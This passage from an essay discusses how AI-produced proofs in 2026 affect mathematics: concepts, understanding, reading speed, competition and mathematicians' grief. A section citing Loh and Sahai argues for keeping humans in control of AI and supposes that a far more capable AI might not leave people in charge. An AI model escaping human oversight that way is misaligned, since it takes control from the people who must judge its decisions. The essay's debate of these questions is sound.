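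Freedman asks mathematicians to accept being scooped as part of the collective effort, which is a lot to ask, judging by the Navier–Stokes dispute. Under his plan, AI would routinely be trained on users' drafts, the practice Buckmaster asked OpenAI about. The users would at least have agreed to it, and the AI would be supposed to name them. But they would still be relying on companies that compete with one another and, in OpenAI's case, sometimes with the users themselves. Freedman, who works at Harvard and at the AI company Logical Intelligence, asks the large AI companies to help build the workspace. His list of intractable problems for people to think about included the Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved six days later.

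His other suggestion, "bulk math", is closer to dynomight's idea of new uses for cheap batteries. Mathematicians usually try to prove one statement at a time. If proofs were easy to produce, they could study thousands of similar statements at once and look for patterns in which ones have proofs.

Researchers already do something like this with a puzzle called *k*-SAT. You get a list of conditions, each involving *k* true-or-false variables, and have to choose values for the variables that satisfy every condition. When *k* is 3 and the conditions are random, this is nearly always possible if there are fewer than about 4.27 conditions per variable, and almost never if there are more. In large puzzles the change is sudden, like water freezing, and you couldn't discover it by solving one puzzle. Freedman expects AI to extend this approach to Diophantine equations, whose solutions must be whole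 numbers, and later to subjects such as knot theory.

At $100 to $1,000 an attempt, a survey of a thousand equations would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. A large project could afford that but most mathematicians couldn't, so this use needs proofs to become cheaper still. Interpreting the failures would be harder than paying for the survey. When a model fails to settle an equation, there may be no proof either way, or the proof may be beyond the model. A survey meant to show what is provable could mainly show what one model can prove easily. Comparing several models would help only if they fail on different equations.

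### Would mathematicians still invent concepts?

These proposals assume that people will go on inventing concepts. Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, explains why people might have less reason to if proofs became easy to produce. Concepts condense a lot of mathematics so that a limited human mind can follow a long argument. A machine that does the routine parts of the argument also saves mental effort. Since machines can do some of the same work as concepts, people will value concepts differently once they have machines.

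Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, compares his solution of an Olympiad problem with that of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* such that the greatest common divisor of *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b* and *b*<sup>*n*</sup> + *a* stops changing once *n* is large enough. Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by a prime number, as number theorists usually do. Primes are convenient because most school algebra, including division, still works for those remainders. After some calculation, he found that the primes dividing *ab* + 1 cause trouble, and he completed the solution from there.

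AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by *ab* + 1, which is usually not prime. For some arbitrarily large values of *n*, *ab* + 1 divides both numbers. If their greatest common divisor stops changing, *ab* + 1 must then divide both of them for every large *n*. But for some of those *n*, both *a*<sup>*n*</sup> and *b*<sup>*n*</sup> leave a remainder of one, so *ab* + 1 must divide both *b* + 1 and *a* + 1. It is too big to do so unless *a* and *b* are both 1, so that is the only solution. Venkatesh does not know why AlphaProof chose *ab* + 1, and it may just have tried many numbers. He argues that a habit that suits human memory and schooling need not suit a machine.

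In one of his papers, Venkatesh built an elaborate set of ideas to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes those ideas, but writes that he and his co-authors would not have made the effort if a machine could have given them the answer.

One of his historical cases shows what mathematicians might lose through such savings. Heinrich Weber, who calculated by hand, studied a family of functions that mathematicians now usually describe with a single function called *j*. Weber preferred three others because their values were often much simpler. At the square root of −11, for instance, one of them takes a value that solves *x*³ − 2*x*² + 2*x* − 2 = 0, whereas the equation for *j* contains the number 653,249,011,576,832. The difference hardly matters to anyone with a computer. But in 1952 Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, used the relations among Weber's functions to solve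 a famous problem posed by Gauss. The functions Weber used to save labour had led to a new idea, and with a computer he might never have needed them.

Machines can also prompt new concepts, as when AlphaEvolve's code led Ellenberg's group to the cubes hidden among permutations. Venkatesh expects people to redesign concepts for communicating with machines, much as they now adjust their prompts. He thinks today's mathematicians and those of the near future might find each other almost unintelligible. Algebraists rewrote their subject several times in the twentieth century, and David Mumford recalled that Zariski and Serre were doing the same thing in totally different languages. These cases show only that mathematics can continue through changes of language this large, and Venkatesh does not offer them as direct evidence about machines.

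### Deciding what matters

If machines can supply proofs in any quantity, someone has to decide which are worth having. Braverman argues that this has always been mathematicians' job. In the past they could mostly rely on whether a result helped to reach an established goal or overcame a notorious obstacle. Now they have to make the judgement openly. He tells them to ask what they *want* to happen to mathematics instead of what will happen to it.

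Braverman accepts that this is moving the goalposts, as critics would say. If someone invented alchemy at noon, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for valuing gold less by dinner. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from how much people value them. It is reasonable to value proofs less when they become easy to make.

The analogy answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it is awkward for his larger claim. Appraisers only report what buyers will pay for gold, and after the invention of alchemy the miners would be out of work however much they loved mining. Mathematicians can decide among themselves what is interesting, but universities and governments decide how many of them to employ. Braverman thinks the cost is a weak objection, because the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. He adds that a world run largely by machines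 will need many mathematically trained people in industry and government to keep humans in charge. That is a good reason to teach a lot of mathematics, but it is a reason to pay for research only if people must have done research themselves to learn to judge a machine's reasoning.

Braverman also needs mathematicians to reach some agreement on "what matters to us", which has no single answer if one camp prizes insight and another treats the subject as a competitive sport. He would have each camp make its case and let the community decide how to combine their views, but he does not expect this to be comfortable.

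### What has already changed

Most of these ideas were still only proposals in early December 2026, and the changes mathematicians had made were smaller. Individuals had changed their habits; Idrissi, for example, had models criticize one another's arguments. Groups had begun to set up shared places for reading and for choosing problems, the stages that become most crowded when proofs are easy to produce.

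One of these is AIM, a public collection of open problems in applied mathematics that Colbrook (2026) introduced on 2 October. Each problem comes with a precise statement, the reason for asking it and references, and mathematicians can post proposed solutions. Colbrook hopes it will give students and early-career researchers in particular a chance to shape what comes next. Another is MathHelm (2026), a place to discuss AI-generated papers, which its scientific committee announced on 13 November in response to the 722 manuscripts from OpenAI. If one reader works out how a badly written proof works and shares the explanation there, the next reader doesn't have to start again. But MathHelm faces the problem that defeated canonization in the Viazovska case, which is that mathematicians still get little credit for explaining somebody else's proof.

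In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) hopes that mathematicians will use AI to sustain their community and its understanding instead of concentrating on automatic solutions to open problems. AIM and MathHelm both fit that hope. Tao's lecture is also an example of how quickly plans go out of date. He had planned it more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but had changed it substantially by the time he gave it in October, five months late.

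The institutions that hand out credit have changed less. On 4 December, while introducing Braverman's post, Aaronson advertised a survey by Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani about FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. The three ask researchers how the conference should change now that machines can prove theorems better than people. A FOCS paper counts for a lot in that field, so the conference's selection rules affect what young researchers choose to work on. Because FOCS picks new papers every year, it could try a rule and drop it much sooner than a university could change how it grants tenure.

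## Does the need to understand limit how fast a person can do mathematics?

In Part 4, dynomight is flexible about what "doing math" might come to mean but insists that it must at least include understanding the mathematics. People can only understand so much in a day, a step dynomight leaves unstated, so there is a limit to how fast a person can do math, however good AI becomes. Dynomight does not put a number on that limit.

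One obvious conclusion is to take the human out of the work entirely, and Dynomight responds "Maybe!" Dynomight also thinks the work could go "a lot" faster even with a human brain still involved.

Mathematicians could still speed up "a lot" despite the limit, because it could be far above their present speed. In terms of Amdahl's law, understanding is the part of the job that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a paper used to take 40 hours, including 8 spent understanding the ideas. If AI did everything else instantly, a mathematician could produce five papers in the time one used to take. If better explanations then cut the 8 hours to 4, the limit would rise to ten.

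In practice, nobody could measure those 8 hours separately, because people often come to understand a proof by struggling to find it. A mathematician who gets the proof from AI skips that struggle but has to spend part of the time saved on understanding the proof some other way.

The first step of the argument is partly a matter of definition, as dynomight seems to acknowledge by putting "I" and "do" in quotation marks. If running a model and publishing its proofs counts as doing mathematics, the limit disappears, so it matters only to someone who thinks it is important to insist on understanding. By dynomight's standard, it is doubtful that anybody has yet "done" the mathematics in the Riemann proof.

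### Thurston's case for understanding

The best-known argument for insisting on understanding is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, a Fields medallist who worked in geometry and topology, thought we should start by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He judged their work by whether it helps people think about the subject more clearly and effectively.

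Part of Thurston's evidence was how people react to computers. Beginners might print out the first 10,000 primes, then find they didn't really want the list. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand why. He thought doubts about whether the proof was correct had little to do with it.

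There are also many ways to understand the same idea. Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object, and what the graph looks like under ever stronger microscopes. He remembered absorbing each as something new, and spending time and effort reconciling it with the others. So there is no single answer to how long it takes to understand a result, because someone can understand it well enough to use it in a week and still be learning new ways to see it ten years later.

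Early in his career, Thurston proved theorems faster than other people could absorb them. His subject was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved several dramatic results in quick succession and couldn't find time to write them all up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field, and some were advising others to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained.

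Thurston thought the field declined because his papers relied on background that newcomers did not have and because he had left other people too little credit to earn. By 1994 he thought few mathematicians understood anything close to what researchers in the field had known at its height. This is only one case, and the explanation is Thurston's own, but it is a worrying precedent for releasing several hundred results in a day.

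Thurston was also defending himself in his essay, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget this context. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn called his essay extremely thoughtful, but felt that he had described the level of understanding a teacher might want to give students and had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published proofs. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, contrast his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology and see mathematical practice very differently.

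So Thurston does not speak for the whole profession. Still, while Lean can now settle much of what worried Jaffe and Quinn, at least for results with a complete formal proof, it does much less to address Thurston's concern.

### Why a correct proof may not help anyone understand

A proof can be valid at every step without the reader seeing why anyone would take those steps. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) gives two proofs that if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, their product is too. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7².

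The first proof uses school algebra. If the two numbers are *a*² + *b*² and *c*² + *d*², then their product equals (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)², which you can check by multiplying out both sides. This proves the result, but it doesn't seem to explain where the formula comes from.

The second proof uses complex numbers, which combine ordinary numbers with *i*, a square root of −1. If you picture *a* + *bi* as the point with coordinates *a* and *b*, then *a*² + *b*² is the square of its distance from zero. Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their distances from zero. If both points have whole-number coordinates, so does their product, and the square of the product's distance is again a sum of two squares. For 5 and 13, you multiply 2 + *i* by 3 + 2*i* and get 4 + 7*i*, which explains the 4 and the 7.

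Lean would accept either proof. But someone who understands the second can also guess that numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*² behave the same way, by using a square root of −2 in place of *i*. Avigad thinks understanding consists of abilities of this kind. A person who understands a proof can justify each step, see how somebody might have found the proof, and find others like it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most people want to know why the steps come in one order and not another.

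The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Reading its 17 million lines of Lean at one line a second would take about 4,700 hours, or more than two and a half working years. A reader who only checked that each line followed from earlier ones would learn only that the theorem is true, which Lean had already established.

But a formal proof can speed up understanding. If Lean has already checked an argument, the reader can skip the checking and look only for the ideas. Thurston thought formal proofs were out of reach at the time, but he expected work on them to help simplify and clarify mathematics.

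Avigad describes the abilities involved in understanding while deliberately ignoring whether they belong to a student, a neural network or a whole community, so on his account an AI could have them. Madore (2026), in *Letter to a worried student*, calls understanding a human activity that computers "cannot do for us". Both could be right. An AI might be able to do everything that an expert who understands a proof can do, but this wouldn't give you the expert's understanding. Dynomight's limit depends only on the second of these claims.

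### How long would it take to read one release?

The limit could be low. If a mathematician needed 30 hours to understand each of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, understanding them all would take 21,660 hours, or about 12 years at 1,800 working hours a year.

The 30 hours is a reasonable assumption. Thurston estimated that specialists could read and understand a paper of 15 or 20 pages in "a few hours or perhaps days", and 30 hours is nearly four working days. Readers from outside the specialty would need much longer, and no one is a specialist in every field the release covers. But many manuscripts are related, and reading just one from each of the 372 groups would take about six years.

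The average result took about three hours of computing, so a person might need ten times as long to understand a result as the model needed to produce it. The gap grows when the company runs many copies of the model at once, because one reader can't study many results at the same time.

But this limit applies to one person, and mathematicians can read in parallel too. Braverman counts roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians in the United States. If they split the 21,660 hours equally, each would need to read for less than three hours. The profession could absorb the release if each paper reached someone who knows the subject. Each mathematician would still understand only a tiny fraction of the release, so no individual's limit would rise.

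### Better explanations

Thurston's other estimates are the best support for dynomight's claim that work could go much faster with a human involved. He thought one specialist could often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes, and that explaining the same proof to a roomful of specialists takes an hour's talk. At one hour each, the October manuscripts would take less than five months.

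He said the difference arises because two people at a blackboard use gestures, pictures and sound effects, and the listener can ask about whatever is unclear. Someone writing a paper has to turn the ideas into symbols, and readers have to turn the symbols back into ideas. This takes time that has little to do with how hard the ideas are.

The quick explanations work only for people who already share a lot of background. When Thurston presented one of his proofs at a summer workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand them. With other parts it was the other way round. This suggests that the limit depends heavily on what you have already learned, and the topologists had spent years learning their field.

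Papers could be more like a good conversation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that mathematicians should define "motivated explanation" more firmly and give new ones the kind of academic credit that proofs get. Rebecca Morris, whom Avigad cites, calls a proof motivated when its presentation helps readers see how they could have anticipated each step. OpenAI made little effort of this kind in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, mentions two results that did not follow the standard procedure, including one whose write-up a person had edited to make it more readable.

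### Letovsky on proof length

If we knew what makes a proof comprehensible, a machine could try to produce comprehensible proofs. Letovsky proposes a simple measure, the length of the proof when it can use a shared library of definitions and theorems. For example, a proof can use the word "group" without defining it, so the definition adds nothing to its length.

You can shorten a proof on this measure by replacing part of it with something already in the library, or by finding an argument that it repeats and stating that argument once. Suppose a proof uses the same 50-line argument in 20 places, which takes 1,000 lines. If you make the argument a lemma and cite it 20 times in one line each, you need only 70 lines. If the library already has the lemma, you need only 20. Letovsky's thesis in the 1980s described software that did something similar for computer programs. It searched for familiar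 patterns and replaced each one with a reference to a library, in the hope that the shorter version would be easier to understand.

He suspects that AI proofs are hard to follow partly because the models don't introduce the definitions that would remove such repetition. If so, software might be able to turn an AI proof into an equivalent one that people can follow. Letovsky also wonders which library would best compress all of known mathematics, since accidents of history have shaped the one we have.

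This fits some of the examples above. The second proof about sums of squares is very short if the reader already knows about complex numbers. Thurston likewise replaces a long passage about coordinates and ten determinants with the word "manifold". He was not sure that such words always gave experts new insight, but thought they made insights far easier to pass on.

Length alone does not determine whether a reader will understand something, though. Thurston once wrote that a certain quantity "measures the helical wobble of a foliation", a very short description that baffled most of the mathematicians who read it. His list of ways to think about the derivative includes a single sentence about Lagrangian sections of cotangent bundles, which would intimidate almost everyone who uses derivatives. Understanding depends on the concepts a reader already knows, and adding a definition to Lean's library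 does not teach it to the reader. Letovsky, who points out that he is not a mathematician, accepts that there may be other criteria and that a comprehensible proof may not be insightful.

Shorter lemmas help for another reason. Avigad compares a reader to a worker assembling a machine at a table, with more parts on the shelves and in a warehouse. The worker can assemble a very large machine if each section fits on the table. Similarly, a long proof made of self-contained lemmas can be easier to follow than a shorter one that requires the reader to remember everything at once.

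Even very effective compression might not be enough for the largest AI proofs. If software made the Riemann proof a thousand times shorter, it would still have 17,000 lines, or over 400 pages at 40 lines a page.

### AI tutors

An AI tutor has the advantage Thurston saw in conversation, because the learner can interrupt it. Freedman writes that AI models have already made mathematicians "study harder than we have since school", since the models are competent in every field and people have to hurry to keep up. Idrissi asks LLMs to explain unfamiliar mathematics. Jo Jiao, a student in Chicago, used to work through old seminar notes on a blackboard but now mostly uses Claude as a tutor. In *Elegy for What's Left of the Normal*, Jiao (2026) calls this more efficient, "but the purist in me feels a little guilty."

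The guilt may have some basis. Sahai (2026) writes in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that struggle is essential to understanding difficult concepts. If he is right, a tutor can save a student time by removing confusing notation, but a tutor who removes all the difficulty leaves the student feeling that they understand when they mostly don't. The student would discover this when trying to prove something similar without help.

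A model teaching old mathematics can draw on many textbooks and lectures by people who understood the subject, but when it teaches a proof that AI has just found, it may have only the proof itself. Alpöge's attempt to get a readable version of the Riemann proof failed badly.

These accounts are all impressions, and METR's programmers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. Avigad's account suggests a better test. Researchers could give one group of mathematicians a new paper and another group the same paper with an AI tutor, then time how long each person takes to prove a variation on the result unaided. If the tutor cut the time from 30 hours to 10, the speed limit would be three times as high for papers of that kind.

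### Reading less, and sharing the reading

Nobody needs to understand everything. As a graduate student, Thurston learned that mathematicians can cite theorems without reading all the papers that prove them, as long as they have some idea of why the theorems are true. A mathematician who read a tenth of the October manuscripts closely and spent fifteen minutes on each of the others would need about fifteen months instead of twelve years. Choosing the right tenth is hard, since fifteen minutes with a badly written paper may not be enough to tell whether it contains a new idea.

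This makes dynomight's minimum less strict than it seems. Mathematicians have always "done" math that rests on results they understand only in outline. If they can treat more of each argument this way, they can work faster, but at some point they understand so little that they are just passing on the machine's output. Dynomight does not say where that point is, and there is probably no sharp line.

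Groups can also share the reading. Sahai imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year trying to understand one set of AI-produced ideas with AI's help. People first learned much of Thurston's later work on three-dimensional spaces in groups. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them. They told him the notes were beautiful, but that working out the details of a single section had taken their seminar three weeks.

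Those three weeks are about the closest thing here to an observed reading speed, and they make 30 hours a paper seem optimistic for really new ideas. Sahai expects demand for this work to grow as AI's breakthroughs accumulate. He argues that deep understanding takes time and that human biology limits how much one person can do, so he doubts that AI will make each person so effective that fewer are needed.

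### Would anybody wait for people to understand?

All these methods assume that somebody will want people to keep up. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti (2026) argues that competition will leave people behind. He expects AI to discover new mathematics, other AI systems to use it in science, and still others to turn the science into engineering. No human would have to understand any of it, and firms that insist on human understanding "will be outcompeted by those which don't". We would then live among marvellous devices that nobody understands.

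With the figures above, a firm that waited for someone to understand each result would take 33 hours for each one, while a rival that didn't wait would take three. Some evidence suggests that firms respond to this kind of pressure. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that people reviewed fell as engineers tried to double their output.

Borretti also thinks that the frontier will eventually be too far away to reach in a lifetime of study. Suppose it takes ten years to reach the edge of a field. If new discoveries add half a year of necessary study every year, a student will need twenty years to catch up, and if they add a full year or more, the student will never catch up. But the distance can also shrink. Calculus was once at the frontier, and schools now teach it to teenagers. People can therefore keep up only if explanations improve quickly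 enough, so it matters a lot that AI was still bad at explaining math in November.

The competitive argument is weakest for pure mathematics, which is mostly done in universities and where customers are rarely waiting for a result. Borretti replies to a similar point about chess, which people still enjoy although computers play far better. He says that chess is self-contained but mathematics drives science, so a superhuman mathematician is useful in a way that a better chess program is not. That gives firms a reason to want the machine, but not to stop anyone else from studying its results. His better argument is that few people can keep up an activity for long without feeling useful or having others care about it.

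Borretti admits to writing with more certainty than he has. He thinks the best argument against him is that training may work much less well in fields where a computer can't check the answers. He also denies that any technology is inevitable and says people can choose not to make themselves obsolete.

Tao hopes they will make that choice. He wants a future in which people's understanding of mathematics helps advance its applications and keep them aligned with what the world needs. On this view, a firm that skipped human understanding would lose part of what makes the applications good.

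Sahai imagines an AI system that designs a fusion power plant based on principles no human has thought of. The plant would produce a terawatt of electricity, and robots are ready to build it. The AI may even supply a proof that the plant is safe, but a theorem holds only within a mathematical model. Someone still has to judge whether the model describes the materials correctly and what the experiments support. Sahai concedes that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision, and that letting AI decide is "a serious position". He rejects it because people would then live with enormous decisions whose reasons no human community understood.

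Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, argues more broadly that people must deliberately keep control of AI. He takes as an axiom that humans should help humanity flourish, and observes that no intelligent species has ever handed decisions about its future to a vastly less capable one. People should therefore not expect a far more capable AI to leave them in charge. He calls for a human expert at every important control point, from banking to drinking water, but there would be far more of these points than qualified people. He concludes that either AI companies will slow down to the pace of the people who oversee AI, or disasters at the unstaffed points will force them to.

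The observation is less impressive than it sounds, because humans are the only clear example of a vastly more capable species. It could also count against Loh's plan, since it suggests people would find it very hard to keep control of such an AI. Loh knows that not everyone accepts his axiom, and some people have called him a "speciesist" for it.

Tao, Sahai and Loh are mostly saying what they think people should value, whereas Borretti is predicting what firms will do, so you can agree with all three and still expect Borretti to be right. Only Loh's claim about disasters bears directly on that prediction, because it gives firms a selfish incentive to slow down. It would work if the failures were obvious and the firms that caused them bore the consequences, but much less well if the damage was gradual or fell on other people. Governments could also require human experts, as they require pilots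 in airliners, and firms would then compete under that rule. A government might hesitate if it feared falling behind a country without such a rule.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not for keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. This distinction removes part of the conflict, because machines could go ahead at full speed while people followed at their own pace. A firm could use a theorem today, and mathematicians could spend the next ten years working out why it is true. That would satisfy someone who values understanding for its own sake, but not Loh or Sahai, who need people to understand the fusion plant before anyone switches it on.

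## How do other mathematicians say the change feels?

In the essay, dynomight is above all astonished by AI's leap in mathematics, even after seeing it make astonishing progress before. Dynomight is also confused by what the essay describes as "a weird moment". But the tone is light, and dynomight sounds neither bereaved nor triumphant, joking about removing "my tiny organic brain" from the work while carrying on with much of the old routine.

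Other mathematicians describe similarly mixed feelings. Braverman noticed both fascination and unease among colleagues, though advances this large would normally just bring excitement. Idrissi is enthusiastic about some of the tools but "extremely concerned" about their environmental, economic and political consequences. Pixton (2026) thinks 2026 was the first year in which LLMs helped Pixton's own understanding more than they harmed it, though the effect was still small. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), one young researcher said that AI had sped up their work and let them think more about the big picture. But they expected AI to overtake them at that too within about a year, so they felt much more pessimistic even though they were getting more done.

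### The loss of discovery

The bleakest account came early, on 25 July, when *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (Hampshire, 2026) described "a profound spiritual crisis" after LLMs had produced several counterexamples to well-known conjectures in about a week. A week later, Willison (2026) wrote that many mathematicians online were having "a collective burst of Deep Blue", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

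Hampshire, who is at the start of a career, was answering the common consolation that people will still be able to judge, explain, teach and enjoy mathematics even if AI proves all the theorems. Hampshire's first reply is that universities pay mathematicians to do those things only because they lead to new theorems. The second, which would hold even if the money were safe, is that creating new mathematics, or even trying to, is one of the ways people have reached something they regard as sacred. Hampshire names Ramanujan, Cantor and Grothendieck among those who felt this. A novelist who was forbidden to write again but welcome to comment on other people's books could still spend every day with literature, but would have lost what mattered most.

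Mathematicians are still free to prove things, and people have always enjoyed learning theorems that somebody else found first. Hampshire responds that learning an old theorem is social because the student follows the path of the person who discovered it. If a machine had found the theorem, there would be no such person. Hampshire is describing what the worst case would do to people and does not predict that it will happen.

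Jake Boggan was sad about losing one particular problem, Barnette's conjecture. It concerns convex solids, such as the cube, in which three faces meet at every corner and every face has an even number of sides. According to the conjecture, you can always walk along the edges of such a solid, visit each corner exactly once and finish where you began. Boggan started on it while studying graph theory in Budapest and kept coming back to it for 24 years. In the summer of 2025 or 2026 (he wrote "last summer"), he believed for a few days that he had solved it. Then he saw it listed as problem 180 in OpenAI's October release. In a comment that Willison reposted, he compared his sadness to hearing that an ex-girlfriend had died suddenly.

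Boggan had worked in many different fields over those years, so his living apparently didn't depend on the conjecture. He also said he had really enjoyed the thousands of hours he spent on it. But the AI proof ended any chance that he would be the one to settle it.

Kahn (2026) writes in *The future of the human mathematician* that much of the daily work is fun, including staring into the distance, filling a blackboard with a colleague, and even the slow work of proofreading. He places himself in a tradition that includes Archimedes, who drew figures in the oil on his skin, and Ramanujan, who rubbed out so much chalk with his elbow that it hurt. People could keep doing all this as a hobby, but they would have to fit it around a job. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues might leave mathematics because they do not enjoy the "maximum AI" version of the job that may be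 coming.

### Mathematics as a doped race

In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), head of the French Mathematical Society, compares the use of AI in mathematics to doping in sport. Gallagher writes that mathematicians first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or rephrase a paragraph, then to do a calculation, and then to decide which calculation to do. Now a "super-prompter" can set thousands of agents on problems that colleagues and doctoral students are still working on.

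The comparison explains how people can dislike a tool and still use it. If a hiring committee prefers candidates with more papers, the first candidate to use AI gains an advantage. Once everybody uses it, there are more papers but no more jobs, and everyone has given up a way of working that they may have preferred. One young researcher in the survey would have liked never to use AI in mathematics and would have followed any rule the whole field agreed on, but without such a rule they felt they had to keep up. Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% spent their own money.

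Gallagher puts much of the blame on mathematicians. They had already made heroes of colleagues with many publications in prestigious journals, and watched, "amused or even flattered", as a foundation put prices on a list of problems. Gallagher wants a "slow maths", modeled on slow food, with time to explore side paths and explain things to other people.

In the comments, a reader named billjr objected that the comparison makes mathematics sound like marathon running, which most people do as a hobby. If mathematicians chose to be slow and contributed less to the other sciences, governments might lose interest and young people would have even less money. This is a serious worry for Gallagher's remedy. The comparison describes the competition for jobs well, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the theorems. A sprinter's doped record is no use to anybody else, whereas an AI-assisted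 theorem may be very useful to an engineer who doesn't care how anyone found it.

### Reasons that survive

Some mathematicians think AI proofs don't change the purpose of mathematics. Baez (2026) quotes Matilde Marcolli, who sees mathematics as a language for making sense of reality and a form of self-expression, like the arts. She writes that from that perspective, machines that solve mathematical problems are "essentially irrelevant". She advises people to ask what mathematics exists only inside them rather than which famous conjecture to work on.

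Baez calls this a healthy attitude. He has never tried to prove famous conjectures. He takes interesting things that don't quite make sense, thinks about them until he has a picture that does, and then explains it. Usually somebody else already knew the result, and he is happy either way. Like Hampshire, he values rediscovery, but he does not say it matters who got there first.

Marcolli's advice suits people who invent their own questions. It would have been little help to Boggan, who loved a particular problem that anybody could look up. It may also be less safe than it sounds. One survey respondent had switched to problems they made up themselves, because AI might solve anything in the literature at any moment, but still feared that somebody would give those to an AI too.

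In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) wants mathematicians to take pride in what LLMs produce. He began writing in the summer, and opened by asking what it would mean to wake up to news that an LLM's output had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and located the zeros of the zeta function. Many colleagues considered this a nightmare. He thought their view was valid, but argued that an insightful idea from an LLM could instead be "a source of communal pride". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof four days before he published, and he left the opening unchanged. The Riemann proof followed ten weeks later.

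Guillen found support for his view in the Navier–Stokes affair, where Buckmaster gave considerable credit for his and Alpöge's construction to ideas from two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If AI proofs generally grow out of human ideas in this way, that is also an answer to Hampshire, because there are people at the end of the path after all. But someone has to identify them, which is much harder with 17 million lines of Lean than it was with a construction its authors could explain. Pride in a shared achievement also does little to help someone who needs a job.

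In *Why I became a professional mathematician* (Vallentin, 2026), Frank Vallentin, a professor in Cologne, asked whether his reasons for entering the profession still convince him. They do, according to Alonso's review, *Reseña de «Why I became a professional mathematician»* (Alonso, 2026). Beauty, depth and working with other people drew him in, and he does not expect even a superhuman AI to change that.

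In *Math, Beauty, and Ego*, A.T. (2026), an undergraduate in the United Kingdom, suggests why some people can say this and others can't. A.T. writes that mathematics is as much about ego as about beauty, and that AI is separating the two. Anyone who proved a beautiful theorem used to get both the beauty and the admiration, so they never had to know which they were working for. Now a mathematician may get a beautiful proof from AI without getting any admiration.

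The distinction is useful, but "ego" is too harsh a word for what Hampshire and Boggan miss. Someone who wants to climb a mountain can be disappointed to go up by helicopter even if they don't want anyone to watch them climb.

### What senior mathematicians owe the young

In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, published on 29 September, Reingold (2026) uses the stages of grief to describe how mathematicians are reacting to AI, and tells colleagues with secure jobs to "Snap out of it." Reingold, who writes on a blog by Stanford's computer science theorists, thinks the mathematical community has stopped denying what AI can do and now lives with some combination of anger, bargaining and depression.

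He uses "bargaining" to mean the hope that work can stay much the same after a small adjustment, such as getting the AI labs to stop proving people's theorems. He also admits that theorems were part of the point, and there are conjectures whose proofs he would love to understand, wherever they come from. Unlike Marcolli, he thinks AI proofs matter a great deal, and he is looking forward to some of them.

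He is hardest on tenured professors who lament being the last generation of human mathematicians. He considers it a privilege to contemplate the end of your profession from a permanent job, and thinks those who have one owe their junior colleagues leadership. He tells junior mathematicians that they have every right to take their time. He adds that a driver who loses a job matters no less than a mathematician whose work has become less enjoyable. He hopes reliable models could let everybody explore ideas the way a fortunate few do now, even if there are fewer professional mathematicians.

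Much of this is good advice about how to behave, and people can follow it while still feeling sad. The stages of grief are less helpful, because ending in acceptance implies that there is nothing left to contest. Gallagher is as senior as anybody Reingold addresses, and wants the profession to end its race to publish. That is too big a change to fit Reingold's description of bargaining, but it isn't acceptance either.

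Three weeks later an anonymous PhD student published a farewell, Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026). The student had planned to become an academic, but had decided to leave after the doctorate and was "heartbroken". The student attributes the decision to a growing conviction that the profession is becoming something they did not sign up for, and not to insecure academic jobs or AI's ability to do better mathematics. The October release strengthened that conviction because it showed how fast one company could disrupt a discipline.

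Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, replied to the anonymous letter within three days. In *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, which Proofs and Prompts published in 2026, he urged mathematicians, especially those who are tenured or tenure-track, to read the letter because many students think the same way. Madore published his own letter to a worried student on the same day as the anonymous one, and told the student that he could not promise anything.

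### What the survey of young mathematicians found

Essays cannot show how common a mood is, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write them. A survey by Brandenberger and two colleagues, all graduate students at MIT, is better evidence, at least for early-career mathematicians. They first surveyed their own department, then opened a wider survey on 17 September, nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. By 8 October, 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States, had responded. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, and a majority worked in pure mathematics.

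Two secondary accounts, Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), report most of the numbers from the survey's charts:

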